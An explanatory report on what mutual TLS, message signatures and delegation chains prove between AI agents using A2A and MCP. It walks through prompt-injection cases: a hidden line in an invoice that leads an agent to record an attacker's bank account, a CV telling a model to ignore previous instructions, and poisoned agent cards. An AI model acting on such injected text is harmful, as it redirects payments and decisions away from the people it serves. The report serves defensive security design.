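# What mutual authentication and message signing can and cannot guarantee between AI agents

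## Agents, messages, keys and signatures

Mutual authentication and message signing are security measures that computer networks have used for decades and that operators of AI agents now apply to traffic between agents. In mutual authentication, each end of a connection verifies the identity of the other. In message signing, the sender attaches to a message a value that only the holder of a secret key could have computed. The receiver uses that value to check which key signed the message and whether the message has changed since. Engineers developed both measures for programs that follow fixed rules, but in an AI agent a language model determines the next action based on text, some of it written by strangers.

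### How agents divide work and pass it on

An agent is a language model together with the software that lets it read inputs, use tools and send messages. The definition in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) is close to this one: at least one generative model, plus "scaffolding software that equips the model with tools". (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

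The agent runtime, the ordinary software around the model, gathers the user's request and any other material into one long text and passes it to the model, which continues it. When the continuation contains a tool call, such as an order to search a folder or send an email, the runtime carries out the call, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. A chatbot asked for a holiday writes an itinerary, while the agent in an example from *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) checks the weather, buys the tickets and books the hotel.

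The runtime also holds the keys. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which a model writes the content of a message, ordinary code signs it, and the private key never appears in any text that a model reads. So when an agent "signs" a message, its runtime produces the signature.

Operators often split a job among several agents. In the layout that Chen and colleagues study, an orchestrator reads the user's request and writes a brief for each worker agent. The workers send back proposals, and a merger combines them into one final action, such as an access grant, a payment schedule or a vendor contract configuration. Each agent works from a shorter text, and the operator can specialize, audit or replace one agent without changing the others. But the user's wishes pass through several model-written messages, any of which can lose or change a detail.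 Some systems also create sub-agents on their own for particular sub-tasks, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

The agents need not belong to one company, either. An agent that books a trip may have to deal with agents that a hotel chain and a railway run, and for that the two sides need a common format. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025 and which more than 150 organizations now support, is one such format. As Ghumare explains in *A2A v1.0* (2026), it standardizes four objects:

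- An agent card is a file that describes an agent: who it is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate.
- A task is a unit of work with an identifier, a history and a state, such as working, completed or waiting for input.
- A message consists of parts, each of them text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data.
- An artifact is whatever the task produced.

A2A treats the remote agent as opaque. The client can see the agent's card and the progress of the task, but not the agent's model, tools, memory or plan. A company that delegates work this way cannot see through the protocol how the agent reached its answer.

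The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, covers the connection between an agent and its tools. An MCP server offers resources (documents and other data), prompts (message templates) and tools (functions that the model can call). Requests to the server are short pieces of structured text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) gives an example that contains, apart from bookkeeping, a method ("tools/call"), the name of a tool ("search_docs") and the phrase to search for. The server's answer then becomes part of the text that the model reads. An agent commonly receives a task over A2A and calls MCP servers to complete it.

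Operators can sign their A2A agent cards, but the A2A specification defines no integrity fields for messages, parts or artifacts, as Chen and colleagues point out. An operator who wants signed messages between agents has to add the signatures separately.

### Hashes, keys and certificates

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a digest. The same data always gives the same digest, and nobody has a practical way to find two different messages that share one, so a digest can stand in for the whole message. Changing one digit of a bank account number in a message produces a very different digest. A digest alone protects little, because whoever changes the message can also compute a new digest and send that instead.

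The remedy is a message authentication code, or shared-key code, which is a short tag computed from the message and a secret key that sender and receiver both hold. The receiver recomputes the tag with the same key and compares the two. According to IEEE's *Message authentication*, an attacker without the key has no practical way to forge a valid tag for a modified message. But since both parties hold the key, either could have produced any given tag. This is why, according to NIST's glossary page *message authentication code (MAC)*, such codes provide authenticity and integrity but not non-repudiation. Integrity means that nobody has changed a message since its sender sent or signed it. Non-repudiation is evidence, which an outsider can check, that a particular key signed a particular message.

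Non-repudiation requires a secret that only the sender holds, and a key pair provides one. The owner keeps the private key secret and can give the matching public key to anyone. A signature is a value computed from a message with the private key, and anyone who has the public key can check it. In the schemes in NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signer often hashes the message first and signs the digest. A signature supports non-repudiation only if the private key stays secret.

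A public key is only a number, so a receiver has to know whose it is. A certificate is a small file in which a certificate authority states, with its signature, that a given public key belongs to a given name. The certificate authority may be a commercial organization or a service inside the company, but the receiver must already have its public key and have decided to rely on it. A principal is any party that can hold a key and appear as the source of a message, whether a person, a service or an agent.

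Mutual TLS, the usual form of mutual authentication on networks, is also based on certificates. The client and server each present one when they connect. Mutual TLS covers the connection between two services but, as Chen and colleagues note, it does not cover the relays, queues or logs that a message may go through. A signature stays with the message, so a receiver can still check it after the message has gone through them.

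### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in material that a model reads, written so that the model treats it as an instruction. The name dates from 2022. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The candidate has no access to the recruiter's system. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker writes something that the system will later process.

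Computer security has met versions of this problem before. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) describes how telephone switches once took commands over the same channel that carried callers' voices, so a caller could whistle a command. By the 1980s, the standard fix was to send commands over a separate channel. Databases had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection attack, someone enters SQL code where the program expects a value such as a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers now prevent this with parameterized queries, which keep the command separate from user-supplied values so that the database can never run a value as a command.

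A language model receives commands and data in a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), with no separate channel for commands. It computes a likely next token from the whole sequence, so it processes the developer's instruction to score the CV and the candidate's hidden line in the same way. Developers can reduce the risk by marking untrusted text and training models to give the developer's instructions priority. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, cites work at Microsoft in which marking the data made injection harder. But the markers are tokens too, and training only makes the model more likely to follow the developer's instructions. David C thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

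Injected text can come in by any route that ends in the model's input, including web pages, emails, tool results and messages from other agents. Agent cards can carry it too. In the second part of the A2A guide, Ghumare reports a case from the security company Palo Alto Networks in which the descriptions and example prompts inside a card contain instructions aimed at the client's model. The Model Context Protocol specification requires developers to treat a tool's description of its own behavior as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server.

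### The attacker on the network and the attacker inside

A network attacker controls part of the path between two agents but holds none of their keys. On an unprotected connection, it can read, alter or delete messages, resend old ones, or pose as one of the agents. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the attacker is a relay between the orchestrator and the other agents. It rewrites one of the user's requirements, for instance by relaxing a threshold or dropping an exception. It cannot sign the altered text without a key, so it leaves the original signature attached.

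An inside attacker works through a participant that the others have good reason to accept. One way to do this is to compromise an agent by stealing its keys or gaining control of its software or model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that keys and tokens are vulnerable to theft when organizations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. They also compare a compromised agent to an insider threat, since it has legitimate access and can appear to function normally while the attacker uses it.

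The other way requires no break-in, because the attacker only leaves text where a legitimate agent will read it. An agent that acts on this text is a misled agent, though it runs unmodified software and uses its own keys. An honest error in an agent's sources can also mislead it, without any attacker.

The same guidance describes a hypothetical case in which an organization gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts so that it can run procurement. Over time, other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because the actions run under a trusted identity, so the organization is slow to notice.

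### The invoice

From here on, this report uses a smaller example, in which three agents handle a company's supplier invoices. The intake agent reads each invoice and writes a short record of the supplier's name, the goods, the amount and the bank account. The approval agent compares the record with the purchase order, which lists what the company ordered and at what price. The payment agent pays the invoice. Each agent has its own key pair and certificate, and all connections between them use mutual TLS. Each agent's runtime signs every message it sends and rejects any incoming message whose signature fails verification.

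An invoice arrives for forty office chairs, totaling $6,000. A person looking at the page would see the account number the supplier has always used. But before the supplier sent the file, an attacker added a line of white text on the white background, claiming that the supplier has changed banks and instructing whoever processes the invoice to record a different account. Text extraction discards color, so the hidden line reaches the intake agent's model with the rest of the invoice. The model follows the instruction, and the new account number goes into the record. The runtime signs the record, which then goes to the approval agent.

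The approval agent's runtime checks the signature against the intake agent's public key and finds it valid. The goods, quantity and price match the purchase order, which doesn't list a bank account, so the approval agent approves the invoice and its runtime signs the approval. The payment agent receives the record and the approval. Both signatures are valid, and $6,000 goes to the attacker's account.

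Nobody altered a message between the agents, stole a key or tampered with any agent's software. Each of the three agents was the one its certificate named, and every signature verified. What could the company properly conclude from this about the account number, and what else did it need to check before the money left?

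## What mutual authentication proves about the two ends of a connection

In the invoice example, the approval agent's runtime must connect to the payment agent's runtime before it can send an approval. The approval agent's runtime opens the connection, so it is the client, and the payment agent's runtime is the server. Both use mutual TLS, so they begin with a handshake, a short exchange in which they agree on secret keys and check each other's certificates. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) sets out the current standard, a minor revision of the 2018 text.

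### The handshake

1. The client sends a nonce (a random number for one-time use), a list of the cryptographic methods it supports, and its half of a key exchange.
2. The server replies with its own nonce, the methods it has chosen and its half of the key exchange. Both sides can now compute the same secret, and they encrypt everything from here on.
3. The server asks for the client's certificate and sends its own. It adds a signature over the exchange so far, and then a message authentication code that covers the signature as well.
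4. The client checks all of this and sends its own certificate, signature and authentication code.
5. The server checks these in turn.

In the classic form of the key exchange, both sides know a large prime p and a number g. The client picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p, the remainder when g^a is divided by p. The server picks a secret number b and sends g^b mod p. Each side raises the value it receives to the power of its own secret number, mod p, and both get g^(ab) mod p. An eavesdropper sees both transmitted values but has no practical way to compute this shared result.

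The key exchange alone doesn't show who is at the other end. An attacker on the path could run one exchange with the client and another with the server, and pass messages between them. The signatures prevent this. Each covers a hash of the handshake messages so far, including both nonces and both halves of the key exchange, so a signature from one handshake won't verify in any other. The signer also puts a fixed label before the hash, one for clients and another for servers, so that nobody can pass off a server's signature as a client's. The authentication code, which uses a key derived from the new shared secret, ties the identity in the certificate to the keys that will protect the connection.

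### What each side can conclude

Rescorla assumes an attacker with complete control of the network. Even then, if the client's last messages pass the checks by the payment agent's runtime, the other end holds the private key for the approval agent's certificate, took part in this handshake and not an old one, and shares session keys with the runtime that nobody else has. TLS then sends data in units called records, each with an integrity check that depends on the record's place in the sequence, so an attacker can't alter, repeat or reorder records within the connection.

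The client has a slightly weaker guarantee than the server. It sends the last message of the handshake and gets no confirmation, so it cannot be sure whether the server treats it as authenticated. The standard lets a server continue with a client that sends no certificate, or one from an unknown authority, as long as the server treats that client as unauthenticated. An operator who wants mutual authentication has to configure the server to refuse such connections.

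The standard also lets the application decide what a certificate means. If the company's certificate authority has issued certificates to fifty agents, all fifty can complete a handshake with the payment agent. The payment agent's runtime still has to compare the name in the certificate with the name of the agent it expects approvals from.

A stolen private key defeats all of this, since the thief can complete new handshakes as the owner. An optional shortcut also weakens the protection against replay. A client that has connected to a server before can send data with its first message, and an attacker who records this early data may be able to send it again in a new connection. Rescorla lists a repeated purchase or money transfer among the possible results, so early data is unsuitable for payment orders.

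### Four definitions of authentication

Security researchers have meant several things by "authentication". *A Hierarchy of Authentication Specification* (Lowe, 1997) arranges the main definitions by strength. Each states what must be true whenever party A completes a run of a protocol, apparently with party B.

| Definition | What must be true | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Aliveness | B has previously run the protocol. | B may have run it with someone else. |
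| Weak agreement | B has previously run the protocol, apparently with A. | A and B may disagree about their roles or about values such as keys. |
| Non-injective agreement | B has previously run the protocol, apparently with A and in the expected role, and both have the same values for a stated set of data. | Several runs by A may match a single run by B. |
| Injective agreement | The same, and each run by A matches a different run by B. | The values may be false. |

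The difference between the last two matters for payments. Suppose an attacker records the messages of one approval and replays them, and the payment agent accepts them a second time. The two agents agree on the supplier, the amount and the account both times, so non-injective agreement holds even though the company pays twice for one approval.

In a full TLS handshake with certificates on both sides, the server gets injective agreement on the session keys and both identities, if the private keys are still secret. The client completes its run before the server has seen the client's certificate, so at that point the client has agreement with the server on the keys but not yet on the client's identity, a gap that Rescorla warns about.

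### An attack by a legitimate participant

A protocol can look as though it provides mutual authentication and still fall short of weak agreement. Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, found such a case in a well-known design that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder had published in 1978. Write {m}Kb for a message m that the sender has encrypted with B's public key, so that only B can read it. If A and B already know each other's public keys, the protocol comes down to three messages:

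1. A sends B {Na, A}Kb, where Na is a nonce that A has just generated.
2. B sends A {Na, Nb}Ka, where Nb is B's own nonce.
3. A sends B {Nb}Kb.

Only B could have read Na in the first message, so when Na comes back, A concludes that B is there. B draws the same conclusion about A when Nb comes back.

Lowe's attacker, X, is an ordinary user of the network with its own key pair, but it can also intercept messages. The attack starts when A opens a normal session with X.

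| Step | Session between A and X | Session between X, posing as A, and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sends X {Na, A}Kx | |
| 2 | | X sends B {Na, A}Kb |
| 3 | | B replies to A with {Na, Nb}Ka, and X intercepts it |
| 4 | X sends A {Na, Nb}Ka | |
| 5 | A sends X {Nb}Kx | |
| 6 | | X sends B {Nb}Kb |

X decrypts A's opening message, which A intended for X, and encrypts the contents again for B. B finds A's name in it and answers with a message that only A can read. X can't decrypt this answer, but it has the form A expects from X, so X forwards it. A finds Na inside, mistakes Nb for X's nonce and sends it back, encrypted for X. Now X has Nb and can finish the run with B. Lowe points out that if B is a bank, X can then ask it to move £1,000 from A's account to X's.

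X didn't break any encryption or steal a key. Under Lowe's later definitions, B has established only A's aliveness, meaning that A ran the protocol, because A was running it with X rather than B.

The repair adds B's name to B's reply, which becomes {B, Na, Nb}Ka. When X forwards it, A finds B's name where X's should be and stops. Lowe conjectured in 1995 that the repaired protocol was safe. According to the protocol catalogue of LSV, a French computer science laboratory, the automated search that had found the original attack found none on the repaired version. TLS 1.3 has an equivalent safeguard. The client's signature covers the server's certificate, so a signature that A makes in a session with X fails if X presents it to B.

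Operators whose agents deal with other companies' agents should expect some participants with valid keys to have bad intentions. A sound handshake stops these participants from impersonating others, but it doesn't limit what they send under their own names.

### What the name in the certificate refers to

A mutual authentication handshake proves that each end holds the private key for its certificate. Anything more depends on who issued the certificate and what they checked first. Inside a company, the certificate often names a workload, a running piece of software such as one service in a cluster. SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identity, identifies each workload by the organization's domain and a path, such as one ending in "accounts-payable/approval-agent". Software on the machine checks properties of the running process, such as the account it runs under or the container image it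 started from. If these match the properties expected for that identifier, the workload gets a certificate containing it. The certificate typically expires within hours, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen key.

When agents from different companies connect, an agent's name also has to identify someone accountable for the agent. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) proposes requirements for this. It is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes the TLS standard. The agent or its runtime must control the key behind the agent's credentials. The identifier should stay the same when the keys change, and it should be traceable to an accountable operator. When an agent acts for a user, its credentials must name both the agent and the user.

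An agent's key, workload identifier and operator stay the same from one invoice to the next, but the text its model reads changes, and that text determines what the model writes. None of the three changed when the intake agent's model read the hidden line. An operator can even rewrite an agent's standing instructions or replace its model without changing the certificate.

A key holder can also act in the name of someone who has no access to the key. *Two Facets of Authentication* (Abadi, 1998) gives the example of a user with a smart card. The workstation generates a short-term key, the card certifies it, and the workstation signs in the user's name, though neither the user nor the card may ever have access to the secret half of the key. An agent runtime is in much the same position as the workstation, because it authenticates as the agent and sends whatever the model has written.

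Abadi also separates two uses of an authenticated message, assigning responsibility and giving credit. A file server that receives a request to delete a file relies on the sender's authority, and the sender takes responsibility for the request. Someone who runs a contest gives the sender of a winning entry credit for producing it. Proof of who sent a message is not enough to establish either responsibility or credit, because principals can delegate authority or pass credit on to others. The payment agent relies on authentication for responsibility. It pays because the approval agent has the authority to approve, and the company can reasonably hold that agent's operator to the approval. The source of the account number is a matter of credit, and that source is the attacker, who has no certificate and took part in none of the handshakes.

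### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets a verifier check which software another machine is running. Protected hardware on that machine hashes the code as it loads. The verifier sends a nonce, and the hardware returns the hashes and the nonce in a report signed with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. If the runtime generates its TLS key inside the protected environment and the report includes the matching public key, the verifier can also tie the connection to that software.

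Attestation catches some compromised agents. If an attacker replaces the runtime or the model's weights file, and the hardware measures both, the hashes no longer match. Protected hardware also makes private keys harder to steal, and King and colleagues recommend that operators keep keys there when they have it.

An agent that has been misled still passes hardware attestation. The intake agent was running the expected code with the expected weights when its model copied the attacker's account number from the invoice. The hardware's measurements did not cover the invoice, which was data that arrived after they were taken.

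The hardware could also measure part of the model's input by hashing the standing instructions, which the operator knows in advance. But attestation compares each measurement with an expected value, and the verifier has no expected hash for a new invoice, honest or not. Even if the signed report covered the whole input and output, it would establish only that this model produced this record from this invoice, which is true in the example even though the money goes to the attacker.

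### Proxies, gateways and queues

So far the two agents have been directly connected. Larger deployments often put an intermediary between them, such as a proxy that spreads traffic over several machines, a gateway at the edge of the company's network, or a queue that stores messages until the receiver is ready. If the intermediary ends the TLS connection, it decrypts the data and sends it on over a second connection with different keys.

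In the design that King and colleagues describe, each organization has a gateway. A message from agent A to agent B crosses three connections: from A to its gateway, from that gateway to B's gateway, and from B's gateway to B. If both ends of each connection authenticate, B's handshake shows that B is connected to its own organization's gateway. B depends on something sent with the message, such as a header or a token, to learn that it began with A. TLS does not protect the message from the gateways, which handle it decrypted.

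Lowe's definitions apply to each of these connections separately. Injective agreement on all three doesn't guarantee agreement between A and B, because a faulty or compromised gateway can change the message between receiving it on one connection and sending it on the next. A queue can also deliver the same message twice, for example after a crash. TLS doesn't detect this, since the second copy arrives as new data on a valid connection. The payment agent could then pay the $6,000 twice, unless its software tracks which approvals it has already acted on.

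Chen and colleagues treat mutual TLS as a complement to message signatures, which remain valid after a message passes through the relays. They didn't test mutual TLS, because all their agents ran in a single process without a network.

### Why mutual TLS gives no non-repudiation

Suppose now the approval agent and the payment agent belong to different companies, and the approval itself names the account to pay. After the $6,000 is gone, the payment company claims the approval named the attacker's account, and the approval company denies it. The payment company has a complete recording of the connection and all the session keys. Can it prove to an outsider that the approval named that account?

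The recording can't prove that the approval agent sent the approval. It does contain the agent's signature, but that signature covers only handshake messages, which came before the approval. It shows that someone with the approval agent's key took part in a handshake with those nonces. For the data that follows, TLS relies on keys that both sides hold, so the sender can deny having sent it, as *TLS-N* (Ritzdorf, Wüst and colleagues, 2018) explains. The payment company could have written its own approval, encrypted it with the keys for the approval agent's direction and put it into the recording. Keeping the session keys as evidence doesn't solve this. In *Please discuss*, a thread on the TLS working group's mailing list, one participant objected to that idea because either party can change the record at any time afterwards.

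While the connection is open, the payment agent can still tell where the approval came from. Its own runtime didn't write it, and only one other party has the keys, so it must have come from the other end. But an outsider can't rule out that the payment company, which also has the keys, wrote the approval itself. A government guide that says mutual TLS provides non-repudiation is therefore wrong about the data sent over the connection.

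Ritzdorf and colleagues built an extension to TLS that supplies the missing evidence. One side, typically the server, keeps a running hash of everything it sends and receives, together with the order of the records and a timestamp. On request, it signs the result with its private key. The other side can then prove to an outsider what passed between them, and can hide passwords and other sensitive parts when it does.

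The proof covers both directions because an answer can be meaningless without the request. If a price service answers "$10", a proof of that answer is of little use without a proof of which stock the client asked about. Similarly, a proof that an agent answered "approved" is of little use without a proof of what it was asked to approve. The extension added less than 1.5 milliseconds per request for responses of up to 10 kilobytes, but it hasn't become part of the TLS standard. Operators who need evidence for outsiders usually rely on signed messages instead.

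## What a signature on a message proves

A signature provides evidence that a recorded TLS connection doesn't, because the receiver can check the signature but couldn't have produced it. Cryptographers define this property precisely, and everything that went wrong in the invoice example could still happen with a signature scheme that meets the definition.

### The standard definition

A signature scheme has a procedure that generates a private key sk and a public key pk, and two more that use them. Sign(sk, m) returns a signature σ on a message m. Verify(pk, m, σ) returns 1 if σ is valid for m, and 0 otherwise. The definition of security, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Ronald Rivest introduced in the 1980s, takes the form of a game:

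1. The signer generates sk and pk and gives pk to the attacker.
2. The attacker picks messages m₁, …, m_q, one at a time, and gets a valid signature on each before picking the next.
3. The attacker outputs a message m\* and a signature σ\*. It wins if Verify(pk, m\*, σ\*) = 1 and m\* is not among m₁, …, m_q.

A scheme is existentially unforgeable under chosen-message attack if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. Formally, that chance must shrink faster than 1/λ^c for every constant c as the key-size parameter λ grows. "Existentially" means that any new message counts as a forgery, even a meaningless one. "Chosen-message" refers to step 2.

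The attacker gets a lot of help in step 2, so a scheme that still prevents forgery is strong. But the messages from step 2 don't count as forgeries. The person who hid a line in the chair invoice made something very close to a step 2 request when they picked an account number and got the intake agent's runtime to sign a record containing it, so no improvement to the signature scheme would have stopped them.

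A second copy of an old signed message isn't a forgery either. The definition also permits a new signature on an old message. In ECDSA, a common alternative to the scheme used below, anyone can turn one valid signature into another for the same message with a simple calculation, so a receiver that looks for duplicates by comparing signatures can miss one. The definition assumes that sk is secret and that the receiver has the right pk.

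Within these limits, signatures work as defined. To check their own setup, Chen and colleagues made 900 one-byte changes to signed messages and tried 600 signatures from the wrong agent's key, and verification correctly failed every time.

### Signing the intake agent's record

The intake agent's model has read the invoice and written this record, which contains the attacker's account number. The record is in JSON, a text format for data with named fields.

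```
{"supplier": "Oakline Furniture", "goods": "40 office chairs",
 "amount_cents": 600000, "account": "88213045"}
```

A signature covers bytes, and two programs can write the same record as different bytes. The documentation for Common Agent Runtime's *car-a2a 0.6.0*, a software library for A2A, gives the example of JSON libraries in Rust and Python that order fields differently. If the sender signs one version and the receiver rebuilds another, an honest record fails verification. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, RFC 8785, prevents this by sorting the fields by name, dropping unnecessary spaces and allowing only one way to write each number and string:

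```
{"account":"88213045","amount_cents":600000,"goods":"40 office chairs","supplier":"Oakline Furniture"}
```

The amount is in cents to avoid floating-point numbers. *End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* (Chapman, 2026), a proposed extension to A2A, advises against using them in signed data because they often cause mismatches between programming languages, even in canonical form.

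Next, the runtime builds a JSON Web Signature (JWS), a standard format for signatures. It writes a short header that identifies the algorithm and the key. It then encodes the header and the canonical record as plain letters, digits and a couple of symbols, and joins the two with a dot. The runtime signs the resulting string, M, so the signature covers the header as well as the record.

The signature scheme here is Ed25519, which does arithmetic with points on a curve. Adding two points gives another point, and multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times. Computing aB from a number a and a point B is fast, but nobody has a practical way to recover a from aB. The standard fixes B and a prime L, slightly above 2^252, such that LB is the zero point. The intake agent's private key yields a secret number a, and its public key is A = aB. To sign M, the runtime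 does the following:

1. It hashes M together with another part of the private key to get a one-time secret number r, and computes R = rB.
2. It computes k, a hash of R, A and M.
3. It computes S = r + ka mod L. The signature is the pair (R, S), 64 bytes in all.

The approval agent's runtime gets the public key A by looking up the key name from the header in its own list of accepted senders. It also checks that the header names the algorithm it expects. Then it rebuilds M from the record it received, computes k and tests whether SB = R + kA. The two sides are equal for a genuine signature, because SB = (r + ka)B = rB + kaB = R + kA. If anyone has changed the account number, M changes, so k changes too and the test fails. Finding an S that fits the new k would require the secret scalar a.

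A JWS can also carry the encoded record inside it. The receiver then verifies the bytes as they arrived, so it needs no canonical form, but it must act on those bytes and not on a separate copy of the record sent with them.

### Replay, reuse and forwarding

The signed record has four fields, all describing the invoice. It doesn't specify the intended recipient, the task it belongs to or when it expires. These omissions are more dangerous in an approval, which releases money.

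A signed payment approval is just as valid when a relay delivers it again a week later, so the signature alone doesn't prevent a double payment. Ghumare notes that A2A allows agents to deliver the same task notification more than once. The usual protection is to include a nonce or unique identifier in the signed part of the message, which the receiver checks against a list of those it has already acted on. An expiry time keeps that list short, because the receiver can reject late messages and delete expired identifiers.

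Even a message that the receiver has not seen before can be attached to the wrong task. If an approval contains only the word "approved" and the amount, anyone who has a copy can attach it to another invoice for $6,000. Including a task identifier in the signed message prevents this, and Chen and colleagues add one, along with a nonce, before signing. The approval should also include a digest of the record. Otherwise, if the intake agent has produced two records for the same invoice, perhaps because it corrected the first, someone could pair the approval with the wrong one.

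Senders can easily leave the recipient's name out of a signed message because they usually know where it is going. Davis (2001), in *Defective Sign & Encrypt in S/MIME, PKCS#7, MOSS, PEM, PGP, and XML*, examined standards that let people sign a message and then encrypt it for a recipient. In one example, Alice signs "I.O.U. $10K" and encrypts it for Bob. Bob decrypts it, keeps Alice's signature, re-encrypts the note for Charlie and sends it to him. Charlie finds Alice's valid signature in a message that only he can read, and concludes that Alice owes him $10,000. In another example, Bob forwards Alice's confidential sales plan to a competitor, and Alice gets the blame.

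The signature shows that Alice wrote the note, but anyone with Charlie's public key could have encrypted it for him. Davis lists five repairs, all of which tie the signature and the encryption together. The simplest is for Alice to include Bob's name in what she signs.

The committees behind these standards already knew about the problem. The group that wrote PEM, an early standard for secure email, regarded forwarding as a kind of replay, which email couldn't prevent anyway, and expected a greeting such as "Dear Bob" to reveal it in most cases. When Davis announced his paper on a mailing list, derek (2001), in *crypto flaw in secure mail standards*, replied that the cryptography was fine and the problem was how applications used it. Davis answers in the paper that ordinary programmers build those applications, and a standard shouldn't depend on their knowing what to add. His argument is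 stronger for agents than for email, because a payment program that reads only the amount and the account number won't catch the wrong name in a greeting, as a person might.

A nonce does not solve the forwarding problem either. If the company has two subsidiaries, each with its own payment agent, someone could forward an approval from one subsidiary to the other. The second subsidiary's agent has never seen the identifier, so the approval passes its replay check, and both subsidiaries pay for the chairs.

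A better version of the intake agent's message looks like this, with line breaks added for readability:

```
{"expires":"2026-12-05T09:00:00Z",
 "from":"intake-agent",
 "id":"b81e5d07-4c1f-4a5e-9d3b-6f20c7a9e114",
 "issued":"2026-12-04T09:00:00Z",
 "record":{"account":"88213045","amount_cents":600000,
           "goods":"40 office chairs","supplier":"Oakline Furniture"},
 "task":"invoice-4471",
 "to":["approval-agent","payment-agent"],
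 "type":"invoice-record"}
```

The signed record names both recipients because the payment agent also receives it. The type field stops anyone from passing off the record as another kind of message with similar fields. The record passes every check even though it contains the attacker's account number, because the intake agent did write the record for this task and these recipients.

### What A2A signs

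In version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a message has an identifier, optional context and task identifiers, a role, its parts, and optional fields for metadata, extensions and references to other tasks. It has no field for a signature, a recipient or an expiry time. The role shows only whether the message came from the client or the server. The message identifier is unique, but no signature covers it, so a relay that handles the decrypted message can resend the message with a new identifier. Artifacts have no signature field either, which confirms what Chen and colleagues reported.

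Agent cards can carry a signature, but signing them is optional. The signer removes fields that hold default values, leaves out the signature field, puts the rest into canonical form and signs it as a JWS. The specification recommends that clients verify at least one signature before they rely on a card. In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers have to turn on signing and verification separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. AG2's documentation also explains that an attacker who can alter an unsigned card can direct the client's calls to another host or remove an authentication requirement.

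The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* presents signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare more cautiously says that signing protects the card's integrity but leaves the client to decide whether to delegate work to the organization behind the key. Ghumare's description is the accurate one, because a card's signature can include a web address for the public key, and a client that accepts any such address will accept a stranger's card signed with the stranger's own key. The signature verifies identity only to the extent that the client can independently establish whose key it is.

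Chapman's proposal, one person's draft and not an adopted standard, would add signed messages to A2A. Each message travels in an envelope with an identifier, the issuer, the time of issue, the content type, a declared purpose, an optional expiry time and an Ed25519 signature. Receivers must reject replayed and expired messages.

The envelope has no field for the recipient, however, so the problem that Davis described could return if receivers checked only the signature. But the agents exchange envelopes over end-to-end encrypted sessions, and each agent uses the same key for both. If Bob forwards Alice's envelope to Charlie, Charlie's software can detect that the session has Bob's key while the envelope has Alice's.

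### Mutual TLS, shared-key codes and signatures compared

| | Mutual TLS | Shared-key code | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | All data on one connection, including its order | One message | One message |
| How long | Until the data leaves the connection, for example at a gateway or queue | As long as the message and the secret key exist | As long as the message and the public key exist |
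| Who can check it | The two ends | Anyone who has the secret key | Anyone who has the public key |
| Who could have produced it | Either end | Anyone who has the secret key | Only a holder of the private key |
| Replay | Detected within a connection, except for early data | Needs an identifier and a receiver that keeps track | Needs an identifier and a receiver that keeps track |
| Secrecy | Yes, except at intermediaries that decrypt | No | No |

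Mutual TLS may be enough for two agents that connect directly inside one company. The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* takes this view of direct traffic within a single trust zone, a group of agents with a similar level of trust, but recommends signatures for messages that cross zones or go through queues.

A shared-key code can also be checked after a message has passed through a queue, and it is faster to compute than a signature. But when more than two agents share the key, each can forge messages from any other. Chen and colleagues ran their experiments with a single shared key, which only their test software held. They later re-signed the stored messages with a separate Ed25519 key for each run's orchestrator and repeated all 832 checks, with identical results. Signatures let the receiver tell agents apart and let an outsider check a message without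 being able to forge one, but they don't catch more tampering than shared-key codes do.

If several agents share a private key, a signature shows that one of them signed the message but not which one. AWS tells operators to create separate key pairs for each trust zone, and it also promises proof of which specific agent sent a message. Signatures can provide that proof only if each zone has one signing agent or each agent has its own key.

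### Signed delegation chains

An agent often acts on authority that someone else has given it. A signed delegation chain lets the receiver trace that authority back to a principal it already recognizes. For example, if a company's bank accepts payment orders from agents and has the finance director's public key on file, it can use the chain to trace an agent's authority to order payments back to the director.

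1. The director signs a statement that the holder of the approval agent's public key may authorize payments of supplier invoices up to $10,000 each until the end of the year, and may delegate this authority once.
2. The approval agent's runtime signs a statement that the holder of the payment agent's public key may pay invoice 4471, up to $6,000, today. This statement includes a hash of the director's.
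3. The payment agent's runtime signs the payment order and sends it to the bank with both statements.

Write pk₀ for the director's public key, pk₁ for the approval agent's and pk₂ for the payment agent's. Link i in the chain then has the form

ℓᵢ = (pkᵢ, scopeᵢ, expiryᵢ, H(ℓᵢ₋₁)), signed with skᵢ₋₁,

where the first link has no earlier one to hash. The bank starts from pk₀ and verifies each link with the key that the previous link names. It also checks that no link has expired and that each scope lies within the one before it, so that no agent can pass on more authority than it received. The hash keeps anyone from attaching the second link to a different grant from the director, such as one with a higher limit.

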